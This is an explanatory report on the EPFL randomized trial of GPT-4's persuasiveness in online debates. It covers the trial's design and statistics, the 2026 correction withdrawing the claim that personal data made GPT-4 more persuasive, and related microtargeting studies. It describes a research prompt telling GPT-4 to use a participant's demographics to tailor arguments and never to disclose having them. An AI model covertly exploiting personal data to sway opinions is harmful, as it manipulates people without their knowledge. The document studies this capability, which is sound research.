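# The EPFL randomized trial of GPT-4's persuasiveness in debate

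## What the trial asked and how the debates were run

The EPFL debate trial tested whether a large language model can out-argue a person, and whether knowing about that person helps. Such a model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own; the trial used OpenAI's GPT-4. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 people in the United States each took part in one short written debate, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation.

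*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who debated GPT-4 when it had those facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who debated an ordinary human. The paper's *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew its claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them.

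The trial came out of Robert West's Data Science Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Francesco Salvi, the first author, worked there and at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, where co-author Riccardo Gallotti is based. Manoel Horta Ribeiro was at EPFL during the trial and had moved to Princeton by the time the journal article appeared. Salvi told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, that he wanted to know whether machines could "out-argue real people" and what personalization would add. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, West worried that people online may be talking to a chatbot without knowing it.

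By 2023 there was decent evidence that a single written message from a model persuades about as well as one from a person. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessors, moved readers by roughly two to four points on a 101-point scale of support for a policy. For a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, the team also tested messages by lay people, which moved readers about as far. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found something similar with propaganda articles. Of people who had read nothing, 24.4% agreed with an article's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

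Studies of personalized persuasion had conflicting results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages fitted to each reader's demographic and political data. The fitted messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the best generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could easily explain. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found an advantage for personalized messages across seven small studies with 1,788 people. Extraverts, for example, preferred an iPhone advertisement that GPT-3 had written for extraverts. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people gave slightly higher ratings to political advertisements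 that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit their personality, but the effect for GPT-3's versions narrowly missed statistical significance.

This disagreement may arise partly because the studies measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement seemed, as Matz and colleagues did in their first studies, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured where people stood on the issue afterwards. The studies that found an effect also used personality traits, while the one that did not used mostly demographics. The EPFL trial is closer to Hackenburg and Margetts, since it used demographic data and asked for opinions. It added conversation, which is how people use commercial chatbots, whereas participants in the earlier experiments read a message and could not reply.

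Personalization, which researchers also call microtargeting, here meant giving a debater the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation to use in choosing arguments. Participants were assigned at random to different kinds of opponent, so the groups differed at the outset only by chance, and a difference at the end too large for chance must have come from the opponent. The team preregistered the trial on 18 December 2023 by publicly filing its planned design and analysis, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data.

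### One participant's path

Participants first completed a short survey, at their own pace, asking for those same six attributes. Every five minutes, the platform, which the team had built on the experiment software Empirica, took everyone waiting with a finished survey, drew a treatment at random and matched each person with an opponent. It also drew a proposition, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and assigned one debater to argue in favor (PRO) and the other to argue against (CON).

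Timing began at that point. In the first minute, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and indicated how much they had thought about it before. They did not yet know which side they would argue, so the assignment could not influence this rating.

The debate itself lasted ten minutes, in a simplified version of the format that competitive academic debaters use:

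- opening (4 minutes): each debater set out the main arguments for the assigned side;
- rebuttal (3 minutes): each answered the other's opening;
- conclusion (3 minutes): each answered the other's rebuttal or restated the initial points.

Sides were assigned at random, so many people argued against their own view. Salvi and colleagues list this among the trial's limitations, along with the tight time limits. Random assignment also made the task odd, because participants spent four minutes building a case for their assigned side before reading anything from the opponent who was supposed to argue them out of it.

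After the debate, participants rated the same proposition again, guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI, and learned the answer. The instructions had discouraged them from spending the debate trying to work this out, since their goal was to be as persuasive as possible. The median participant took 16 minutes in total and earned the equivalent of $3.15.

### The four treatments

The trial varied the opponent (human or GPT-4) and whether the opponent had the participant's personal data, which gives four treatments. Debates between two people without personal data are the baseline for the other three. The researchers ran each treatment on three groups of topics, which they had sorted by the strength of people's opinions, so the design was 2 × 2 × 3. Each of the 12 conditions had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half of the debates were between two people and half were between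 a person and GPT-4, so the trial needed 900 people.

| Treatment | Debates | People taking part | People whose opinions entered the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human opponent (baseline) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human opponent with personal data | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The last column is smaller because, in debates between two humans with personal data, only one debater saw the other's survey answers. The researchers analyzed only the debater whose answers the opponent saw, who was in the same position as someone debating GPT-4 when it had their personal data.

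The trial used gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that preceded the journal article, includes the full prompts. The researchers told GPT-4 to pretend it was in an online debate, gave it the proposition and its side, and limited it to one or two sentences per stage. They also told it to avoid greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The platform added the participant's opening to the prompt for the rebuttal, and the participant's rebuttal to the prompt for the conclusion.

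In the treatment with personal data, the prompt also listed the participant's six survey answers, with the word "important!" next to political orientation. It instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to find arguments more likely to persuade this opponent, and never to mention the answers or that it had them. Human opponents with personal data saw the same six answers, but had to read them and decide how to use them within the same few minutes.

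Only GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences, and the human debaters wrote longer texts. The limit handicapped the model if longer arguments persuade better, but helped it if people under time pressure prefer short, clear ones. The trial did not vary length, so its data cannot be used to tell which.

### How sixty topics became thirty

The team began with 60 candidate propositions from sources such as the website ProCon.org and the practice topics of the National Speech & Debate Association. It wanted broad, divisive questions that anybody could understand and quickly argue from either side. This ruled out whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster, which was too technical, and whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, which needed data and research.

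In November 2023 the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate the 60 candidate propositions. Twenty workers scored each proposition from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how debatable they found it. Each batch also included an attention check, "Should people work twenty months per year?", and the researchers excluded anyone who did not disagree. They then dropped the ten propositions with the largest gap between the number of people agreeing and the number disagreeing. Of the remaining 50, they dropped the 20 that workers rated least debatable.

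Topic strength sorted the 30 survivors into three groups of ten. If $A_i$ is the agreement that annotator $i$ reported, the strength of a proposition is

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} |3 - A_i|,$$

the average distance of the answers from the neutral 3. The formula takes the distance person by person and averages afterwards. A proposition that split people into two equally fierce camps would thus score 2, the maximum, even though its average answer would be exactly neutral.

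Abortion fell in the low-strength group, although one would expect it near the top on this definition. The same group includes the death penalty and whether the penny should stay in circulation. The high-strength group includes school uniforms and whether arts education is as important as science and math, as well as more obviously heated topics such as race in college admissions and bathroom access for transgender people. Twenty annotators are few for this purpose. Each answer counts as 0, 1 or 2, so four people switching from "agree" to "strongly agree" would raise a topic's score by 0.2, which could plausibly move it into another group.

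Salvi and colleagues could check the topic groups against the trial's own data, because the distance of each participant's first rating from neutral also measures strength of opinion. In the working paper, they reported that the groups correlated "very poorly" with this measure, and that participants' own ratings were far better at predicting who would change their answer. The journal article nevertheless describes strength as reflecting how controversial a topic is and how easily opinions on it can be swayed, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. It is safer to read "low", "medium" and "high" as labels for three particular lists of ten propositions.

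### Recruitment, exclusions and a change of plan

Participants came from Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. They had to be at least 18 and in the United States, since most of the propositions concern American issues. Each person could debate only once. Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers. The sample was fairly young, with 45% under 35 and fewer than 5% aged 65 or older.

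Participants could have skewed the comparison between humans and GPT-4 by using a chatbot themselves, so the researchers told them this was forbidden and then read every debate. They excluded 20 debates in which at least one person showed clear signs of AI use (impossible typing speeds, ChatGPT's standard style) or plagiarism, and another 13 with empty, nonsensical, very short or incomplete answers. They reposted the affected tasks for other workers, so the 900 participants are those who remained after the exclusions.

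The 33 excluded debates were about 5% of all that took place, which is not alarming. But the exclusions by hand involved judgment, and according to the article, the researchers did not collect or analyze the data blind to treatment. The exclusions also probably removed a larger share of the debates between two people, because either person could break a rule, while debates with GPT-4 had only one human participant.

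The design also departed from the preregistration. The December 2023 plan had nine conditions in a 3 × 3 layout, with three types of opponent (a human, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with personal data) for each of the three topic groups. A human opponent with personal data was optional, to be run on a sample of topics if resources allowed. Salvi and colleagues instead ran this condition on all 30 topics, at the same size as the others, and described the final design as 2 × 2 × 3. They also ran the analysis they had originally planned and found results consistent with the main ones.

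Adding a treatment is a mild departure, since it leaves the planned comparisons in place. But the evidence for the added treatment is slightly weaker than for the other three. When the working paper came out, with 820 participants, the other treatments had their full 150 debates and this one had 110. The team ran the remaining 40 debates, with 80 new people, after publishing those first results. These people were presumably not randomly assigned among all four treatments as the earlier participants were, because only one treatment still had places to fill.

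## How opinion change was measured and what the trial found

A rise from 3 to 4 on the 1-to-5 scale moves a participant toward an opponent who argued in favor but away from one who argued against, so averaging the raw ratings from before and after the debate would not show whether opponents were persuasive.

Salvi and colleagues therefore converted each rating into an aligned agreement score, on which a higher number always means closer to the opponent's side. If $A$ is the participant's rating, the aligned score is

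$$\tilde{A} = \begin{cases} 6 - A & \text{if the participant argued PRO} \\ A & \text{if the participant argued CON.} \end{cases}$$

If a participant argues for school uniforms and their agreement falls from 4 before the debate to 3 after it, their aligned score rises from 2 to 3, one step towards the opponent. If they argue against uniforms, the same change in agreement lowers their aligned score from 4 to 3, one step away from the opponent.

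The conversion assumes that rating agreement with a proposition at 4 is the same as rating agreement with its opposite at 2, which seems reasonable. Because sides were assigned at random, some participants already agreed with their opponent at the start, and those with an aligned score of 5 had no room to move closer. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the starting score.

### The statistical model

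Salvi and colleagues analyzed the answers with a partial proportional odds model, which relies only on their order. Linear regression would treat the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 2 to 3, but nobody knows whether the steps between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" are equal. The researchers cite earlier work showing that linear regression on such answers can produce systematic errors.

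The model cuts the five-point scale in each of the four possible places. At each cut $a$, it estimates the odds that a participant ends above the cut, meaning the probability of ending above it divided by the probability of ending at or below it. Salvi and colleagues set out the equation in the working paper. In simpler notation, and without optional control variables, it amounts to:

$$\log \frac{P(Y > a)}{P(Y \le a)} = \alpha_a + \gamma_a X + \tau, \qquad a = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

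$X$ and $Y$ are the aligned scores before and after the debate, and $\tau$ is the treatment coefficient, which is zero for the baseline. Because $\tau$ does not depend on $a$, each treatment has a single odds ratio, $e^{\tau}$, for the whole scale. For people with the same starting score, $e^{\tau}$ is the odds of ending above any given cut in that treatment divided by the same odds in the baseline. A positive $\tau$ means that people in that treatment tended to end closer to their opponent's position than people in the baseline did.

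The coefficient for the starting score varies with $a$, which is why the model is only "partial". A simpler model would have held that coefficient constant too. The researchers used a Brant–Wald test to check whether each variable has the same influence at every cut. The starting score clearly failed the test, while the three treatments passed, though the one using humans with personal data passed only narrowly (P = 0.06).

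The statistical model used answers from 750 people, including both people in each baseline debate. Each pair argued about the same topic and read each other's arguments, so their answers were not independent. The researchers used clustered standard errors to account for this. Without them, the analysis would have treated the 150 baseline debates as 300 independent answers and could have misstated the precision of the results.

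### Comparisons with the baseline

Salvi and colleagues compared each treatment with debates between two people without personal data:

| Treatment | Change in odds of ending closer to the opponent's side | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human opponent with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

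The 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero change, the effect is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the baseline of ordinary human opponents. Its estimated 81% increase in odds is imprecise, since the confidence interval runs from a modest advantage to odds more than two and a half times as high. The evidence that it beat human opponents is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of its advantage.

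The article's description of GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with human opponents is too strong. The interval includes a moderate disadvantage and an advantage nearly as large as the headline result, so the trial did not show that the two were equal. Similarly, the estimate for humans with personal data is below the baseline, but the data do not rule out that the information helped them somewhat.

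A direct test of whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive would compare the two GPT-4 treatments with each other, which none of these comparisons does. Salvi and colleagues withdrew their claim about that comparison in 2026.

Chance differences between the groups do not seem to explain the main result. When Salvi and colleagues added all six personal attributes to the statistical model in the working paper, the coefficient for GPT-4 with personal data fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, or from about 82% higher odds to 77%. Only political affiliation had a significant effect. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending closer to their opponent's side, whoever the opponent was. But the model had 25 demographic coefficients, and about one in twenty would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if none had a real effect.

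### What the 81.2% means

An 81.2% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability, except when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 30% of baseline participants end above some point on the scale. Their odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of about 0.78, which is a probability of 44%. Misreading "+81.2%" as an increase in probability would give 54%. If 60% of baseline participants ended above the point, the same mistake would give an impossible 109% instead of the correct 73%.

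Odds ratios are often misread as ratios of probabilities. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, give the example of a hypothetical drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive, compared with 70% of those on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The paper also describes a newspaper report that doctors were 40% less likely to refer women and Black patients for a heart procedure. The 40% came from an odds ratio, and doctors were actually 7% less likely to refer them.

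The 81.2% figure is an increase in the odds of ending with a higher aligned score. It also does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81% of minds, or 81% more minds than people did. Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* came close with "boosting the odds of changing someone's mind by 81.2%", but a participant who starts at an aligned score of 4 and stays there has ended above 3 without changing their mind. The estimate reflects persuasion only because the statistical model compares participants who started at the same score.

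### Where the 64.4% comes from

Salvi and colleagues offer a second figure as the more intuitive one: GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". This is the odds ratio in another form:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

To see why the conversion works, imagine drawing one participant from the baseline and one from the debates against GPT-4 with personal data, both with the same starting score. Cut the scale in two, and let the chance of ending in the upper part be $p_0$ for the baseline participant and $p_1$ for the other. GPT-4 "wins" the pair if only its participant ends in the upper part, and the human opponent wins if only the baseline participant does. The ratio of GPT-4's wins to its losses is

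$$\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)},$$

which is exactly the odds ratio. With 1.812 wins for every loss, GPT-4 wins 64.4% of the pairs that are not ties.

In the example with 30% and 44%, GPT-4 wins 30.6% of the pairs, the human opponent wins 16.9%, and 52.5% are ties. The 64.4% figure excludes ties, so it describes fewer than half of the pairs. *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials* (2024) raises the same concern about the general measure, a ratio of wins to losses devised by the statistician Alan Agresti. The ratio leaves out ties, which can be common and informative when an outcome has only a few possible values.

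The conversion is exact only for a two-point scale, and the trial's scale had five points. Agresti and Tarantola (2018), in *Simple ways to interpret effects in modeling ordinal categorical data*, give an approximation that treats the answers as rough measurements of a continuous underlying opinion, on which two people never tie exactly. It converts an odds ratio of 1.812 to about 60%. With either method, 50% would mean no difference.

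Several accounts misreported the figure. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 "was 64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". The summary in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* has "64% more persuasive", although the publisher's press release on the same page correctly has "64% of the time". Dolan mentioned the exclusion of ties but described the figure as a share of debates, even though nobody declared a winner in any debate and GPT-4 and a human never tried to persuade the same participant. Salvi told Dolan, without mentioning ties, that 64% was "not a tiny edge; it's a landslide", which seems overstated for a figure that excludes every pair in which the two opponents did equally well.

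### How far opinions moved

The average change in points is easier to picture than an odds ratio. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues reported that the aligned score fell by an average of 0.22 points in the baseline and rose by an average of 0.14 points when people debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data, a difference of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. In the journal article, they used a linear regression as a simpler check and found the same difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.60.

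More than half of that gap, 0.22 of 0.36, comes from people in the baseline moving away from their opponent and towards the side they had to argue. People also moved away from their opponent, on average, in two of the other treatments. Only those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved towards their opponent, by an average of 0.14. Individual changes in that group had a standard deviation of 1.18, which for 150 people implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the average is not clearly different from zero. The fall in the baseline is about three times its standard error, before allowing for the link between the two people in each debate. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that people moved away from human opponents than that they moved towards GPT-4.

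Salvi and colleagues call the drift a "backfire" effect and connect it with earlier findings that people harden their opinions when they express them or encounter disagreement. They attribute it partly to the experiment's design, because participants made their own arguments before reading their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves.

Self-persuasion fits the design better than backfire does. Because sides were assigned at random, moving towards the assigned side often meant moving away from one's original opinion. Suppose someone who dislikes school uniforms has to defend them and ends up disliking them less. Their view has softened, but the aligned score counts the change as a move away from the opponent. There is also good evidence of self-persuasion in real debates. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions that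 assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more in their assigned position, and the effect persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

If self-persuasion is the explanation, it should have affected all participants, since they all wrote an opening under the same conditions. The full 0.36 points could then still be GPT-4's advantage over a human opponent, with the model's arguments roughly canceling out the effect of the participants' own. The human opponents may also have been persuasive, but not enough to overcome that effect. Because no group wrote a case without facing an opponent, the trial cannot separate the effect of participants' own arguments from the effect of their opponents' arguments. It measures how persuasive GPT-4 was compared with people, but not how persuasive either was compared with having no opponent.

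Another analysis in the working paper suggests that GPT-4 with personal data did more than keep participants from hardening their views. The researchers looked at whether participants changed their rating at all, in either direction. Those who debated GPT-4 with personal data had about 52% higher odds of changing their rating than those in the baseline (P = 0.04), while the other two treatments made almost no difference. If GPT-4 had only kept views from hardening, the odds should have gone down.

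### Results by topic group

Salvi and colleagues also fitted their statistical model separately for the low-, medium- and high-strength topics. The effect of GPT-4 with personal data was statistically significant in the low and medium groups but not in the high group, where it was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). The other two treatments did not differ significantly from the baseline in any group.

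Gizmodo concluded that there was "no indication" GPT-4 would debate better than a person at the Thanksgiving table. Dolan called the high-strength group "highly polarizing topics" and linked the weaker result there to research on how hard it is to sway people with strong views.

The trial gives little basis for claiming that GPT-4 fails on some topics. Each group had only a third of the data, with 50 people who debated GPT-4 with personal data and 100 in the baseline, so a fairly large effect could easily miss significance. The estimate of +64.2% is not far from the overall +81.2%, which lies well inside the interval. Showing that GPT-4 does worse on some topics would require comparing the groups directly, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in another is not such a comparison. The preregistered 3 × 3 analysis found a significant effect in all three groups, so the non-significant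 result depends on which reasonable analysis is used.

The labels are also a problem, because abortion is in the low group and school uniforms are in the high one. Each treatment had only five debates on any one topic, which is too few to conclude that GPT-4 argues well about abortion and struggles with school uniforms, as the results would imply if taken at face value.

Participants' own starting opinions are a better guide to whether strong views are harder to change. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues found that people who started with a moderate opinion (2 or 4) had 73% higher odds of changing their rating than people who started at neutral. Those who started at either extreme (1 or 5) were about as likely to change as the neutral group. Strong opinions were more stable than moderate ones, but people at the extremes can move in only one direction, which may account for some of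 the difference. This analysis pooled all kinds of opponent, so it does not test whether GPT-4's advantage shrinks when people feel strongly.

### The two versions of the headline figure

Some accounts of the trial give 81.7% and 820 participants, and others 81.2% and 900. The first pair comes from the working paper, which Salvi and colleagues posted on 21 March 2024, before they had finished the treatment in which human opponents had personal data. EPFL's article about the research also gives 820 participants. The second pair comes from the journal article, which appeared online in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 19 May 2025 and, according to Salvi and colleagues' publication record at Princeton, in its August issue.

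The debates added for the journal article were all between humans, but the estimates for GPT-4 also changed slightly. This is probably because the statistical model estimates the influence of starting opinions from all four treatments together, so adding people to one treatment affects the estimates for the others. The estimate for GPT-4 without personal data went from +21.3% to +21.9%, and the estimate for humans with personal data went from −17.4% to −15.7%. None of the three comparisons with the baseline gained or lost statistical significance.

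## Whether the personal data made the difference

Only a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 treatments can test whether the personal data helped. GPT-4 with the data significantly beat ordinary human opponents, and GPT-4 without it did not, but neither result would be surprising if the data had no effect and GPT-4's true advantage were 50% in both treatments, because 50% lies inside both confidence intervals.

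### The correction of September 2026

In both the working paper and the 2025 article, Salvi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. Both times they gave only a P value, 0.04, for this comparison.

Salvi and colleagues corrected the claim on 3 September 2026. They had made a calculation error, and repeating the analysis with the right reference category gave P = 0.0678. The corrected article rounds this to 0.07 and adds an estimate that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The difference is therefore not statistically significant.

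Anyone can check the estimate from the published results. Both GPT-4 treatments have an odds ratio relative to the same baseline, so dividing one by the other cancels the baseline out:

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

The original figures therefore already implied an effect of about 49%, and the correction changed only its uncertainty. P = 0.04 was never strong evidence, and 0.07 is only slightly weaker. The conclusion changed more, because Salvi and colleagues now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalization gives GPT-4 an extra advantage, and they advise caution in attributing the result to personalization alone. The comparisons with the baseline, including the 81.2%, are unchanged.

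The rewording is incomplete. In the 2025 Discussion, Salvi and colleagues ask why debates against GPT-4 with personal data were "significantly more effective" than debates against GPT-4 without it, and the correction does not list that sentence among the passages it replaces. One of the replacements also makes sense only if the personal data produced the effect. It calls the effect "particularly remarkable", and the rest of the sentence, which is unchanged, explains that this is because the researchers collected so little personal information.

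### Was the trial too small?

Salvi and colleagues attribute the non-significant result to limited statistical power, meaning the trial had too few people to detect an effect reliably. A rough calculation from the published interval supports this explanation. If personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference slightly less than half the time. Reaching the conventional 80% chance would have required about 350 people in each GPT-4 treatment instead of 150.

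But the personal data may have had no effect, rather than one the trial lacked the power to detect. If so, the two GPT-4 treatments are two samples of the same thing, and the best estimate of GPT-4's advantage over ordinary human opponents is their average. On the log-odds scale, that average also happens to be about +49%, and judging from the published intervals, it would probably be significant (P of about 0.01, again a rough calculation). GPT-4 would then have been better than the human debaters with or without the data, and chance would have pushed one estimate up to 81.2% and the other down to 21.9%.

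Taken at face value, the estimates imply that about two-thirds of GPT-4's advantage over human debaters, measured in log-odds, came from having its opponent's six survey answers. The results favor this reading, but they don't rule out that the personal data made little or no difference.

### Whether GPT-4 used the data better than people did

The corrected article still describes GPT-4 as "leveraging personal information more effectively than humans". This is easy to confuse with a well-supported claim, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans with personal data. The odds ratio between those two treatments is 1.812/0.843, or about 2.15, and a rough calculation puts it well beyond what chance would explain. But GPT-4 could have been more persuasive simply because it was a better debater, even if the personal data didn't help it.

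The claim about using the data requires a comparison of two differences: how much the data added for GPT-4, and how much they added for people. The data multiplied the odds by about 1.49 for GPT-4 and by 0.84 for humans. Neither change was statistically significant. Their ratio is

$$\frac{1.812/1.219}{0.843} \approx 1.76.$$

The correction restates the claim without a test of this ratio, but the published intervals allow an approximate one. They imply standard errors of about 0.22 for GPT-4's change and 0.19 for the humans', both on the log-odds scale. If the groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is

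$$\sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.19^2} \approx 0.29.$$

The logarithm of the ratio, 1.76, is about 0.57, nearly two standard errors from zero. That gives a P value of about 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.0 to 3.1.

This is a rough calculation, not a result that Salvi and colleagues report. It assumes independence, which is reasonable because the four groups consist of different people, but the statistical model estimates all the treatments together. An exact analysis could put a result this close to the threshold on either side of it. The team has published the debate data, so other researchers could run one. For now, the trial gives a hint that GPT-4 made better use of the personal data, but the corrected article's phrase "provide evidence" is a little strong.

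Even if the ratio is real, nearly a third of it (in log-odds) comes from people apparently doing worse when they had the data. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that these debaters had no extra time to use the information. People given a day to prepare might have done better with it, in which case GPT-4's apparent skill at tailoring would be partly due to the time limit.

### The search for a mechanism

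Personal data could change how persuasive GPT-4 was only by changing what it wrote. Salvi and colleagues looked for such changes with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions and scores texts for qualities such as analytical thinking. They also measured how easy the texts were to read and, in a separate analysis, used a trained classifier to score each opening for social content, such as factual knowledge, trust or appeals to similarity.

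The analyses showed that GPT-4 wrote more analytically and relied more on facts than the human debaters did. The humans' texts were easier to read, used "I" and "you" more often, and made more appeals to similarity and trust. Some of these differences reflect the instructions in GPT-4's prompt.

Personal data made almost no difference to writing style. The distributions for GPT-4 were very similar with and without the data, and so were those for humans.

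Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but not how it wrote about them. This is plausible. GPT-4 could defend a basic income to a Republican as a replacement for welfare bureaucracy and to a Democrat as a way to reduce poverty, and counting the pronouns would not reveal the difference. They offer an example debate to show how this might work, but call the process "a very open question".

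After the correction, there may be nothing to explain. GPT-4's texts would also look the same with and without the personal data if it had mostly ignored that data. The style measures cannot settle this, because they were not designed to detect a change of subject. A better check would be to show readers GPT-4's arguments and have them guess the opponent's political affiliation. If they guessed no better for the debates with personal data than for those without, GPT-4 probably did little tailoring.

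### Other tests of personalization

The earlier experiments on personalization may also have produced different results because they compared personalized messages with different alternatives. In their first studies, Matz and colleagues showed people the iPhone advertisement for extraverts next to one for introverts and asked which was more effective. An extravert who prefers the first may like the tailoring, or may just dislike an advertisement meant for somebody else.

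Hackenburg and Margetts separated these possibilities by including messages that GPT-4 had fitted to the wrong attributes. Those messages moved opinion by 3.12 percentage points, about half as much as the best generic messages, and the difference was statistically significant. Correctly fitted messages fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Fitting a message to the wrong person seems to make it less persuasive, which would make correct fitting look effective in any study that compares it with mismatched messages. Each additional attribute used to fit a message added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant.

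The choice of outcome also matters, because personalization can evidently make a message seem more persuasive without making people more willing to act on it. In one of their later studies, Matz and colleagues showed each person only one message about a product and one about climate action. People gave higher ratings to messages that matched their personality or politics, but they were not willing to pay or donate significantly more.

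The two teams also disagree about which personal data should make messages more persuasive. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), two of the researchers behind the personality studies argued that one should expect a null result from "simple sociodemographics", as opposed to "rich psychological characteristics". Hackenburg and Margetts replied that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have access to such data.

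The EPFL trial used demographic data, which Teeny and Matz consider a weak basis for personalization. If they are right, a 49% increase in odds from six basic facts is surprising and needs stronger evidence than P = 0.07.

Two more papers fit the same pattern. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial political issues. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested political advertisements matched to personality instead, and found that they kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

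### A much larger experiment

All of these studies were too small to detect a slight benefit from personalization. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) had far more data. Its abstract gives 76,977 participants, a number that was the subject of a correction in February 2026. This is the total across three experiments, and many people took part more than once. According to the accepted manuscript, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 42,357 different people took part.

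The participants, all UK adults, discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also randomized whether the model had personal information about the participant.

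Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing:

- **Prompting:** the model received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained models further on conversations that included this information, along with details such as age, gender, education and party.
- **Choosing replies:** a second model, called a reward model, used the same information to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive.

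Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, making the models only about 5% more persuasive. No method gained a full point. In the largest single comparison, adding the personal data to GPT-4o's prompt gained 0.62 points. For the open Llama models, fine-tuning gained almost nothing (0.02), while using the data to choose replies gained 0.89.

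Other changes mattered more than personal data. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.60 points against 8.34). Using a reward model to pick a small Llama model's most promising replies raised its effect from 5.93 points to 8.97, a 51% increase. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text, were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness.

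Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, in which the model appeals to the listener's own values. We would expect a debater with personal data to do something similar, but moral reframing worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, although the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. In the EPFL trial, GPT-4 relied on facts more than its human opponents did, with or without personal data, which may partly explain its advantage over them.

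### How far the results can be compared

"Personalization" covers rather different things in these experiments:

| Study | What the model knew | What the personalized version was up against | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one psychological trait | Mostly messages for other kinds of people | Ratings of messages; willingness to pay |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political attributes | The best generic message | Opinion on the issue |
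| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Opinion on the issue |
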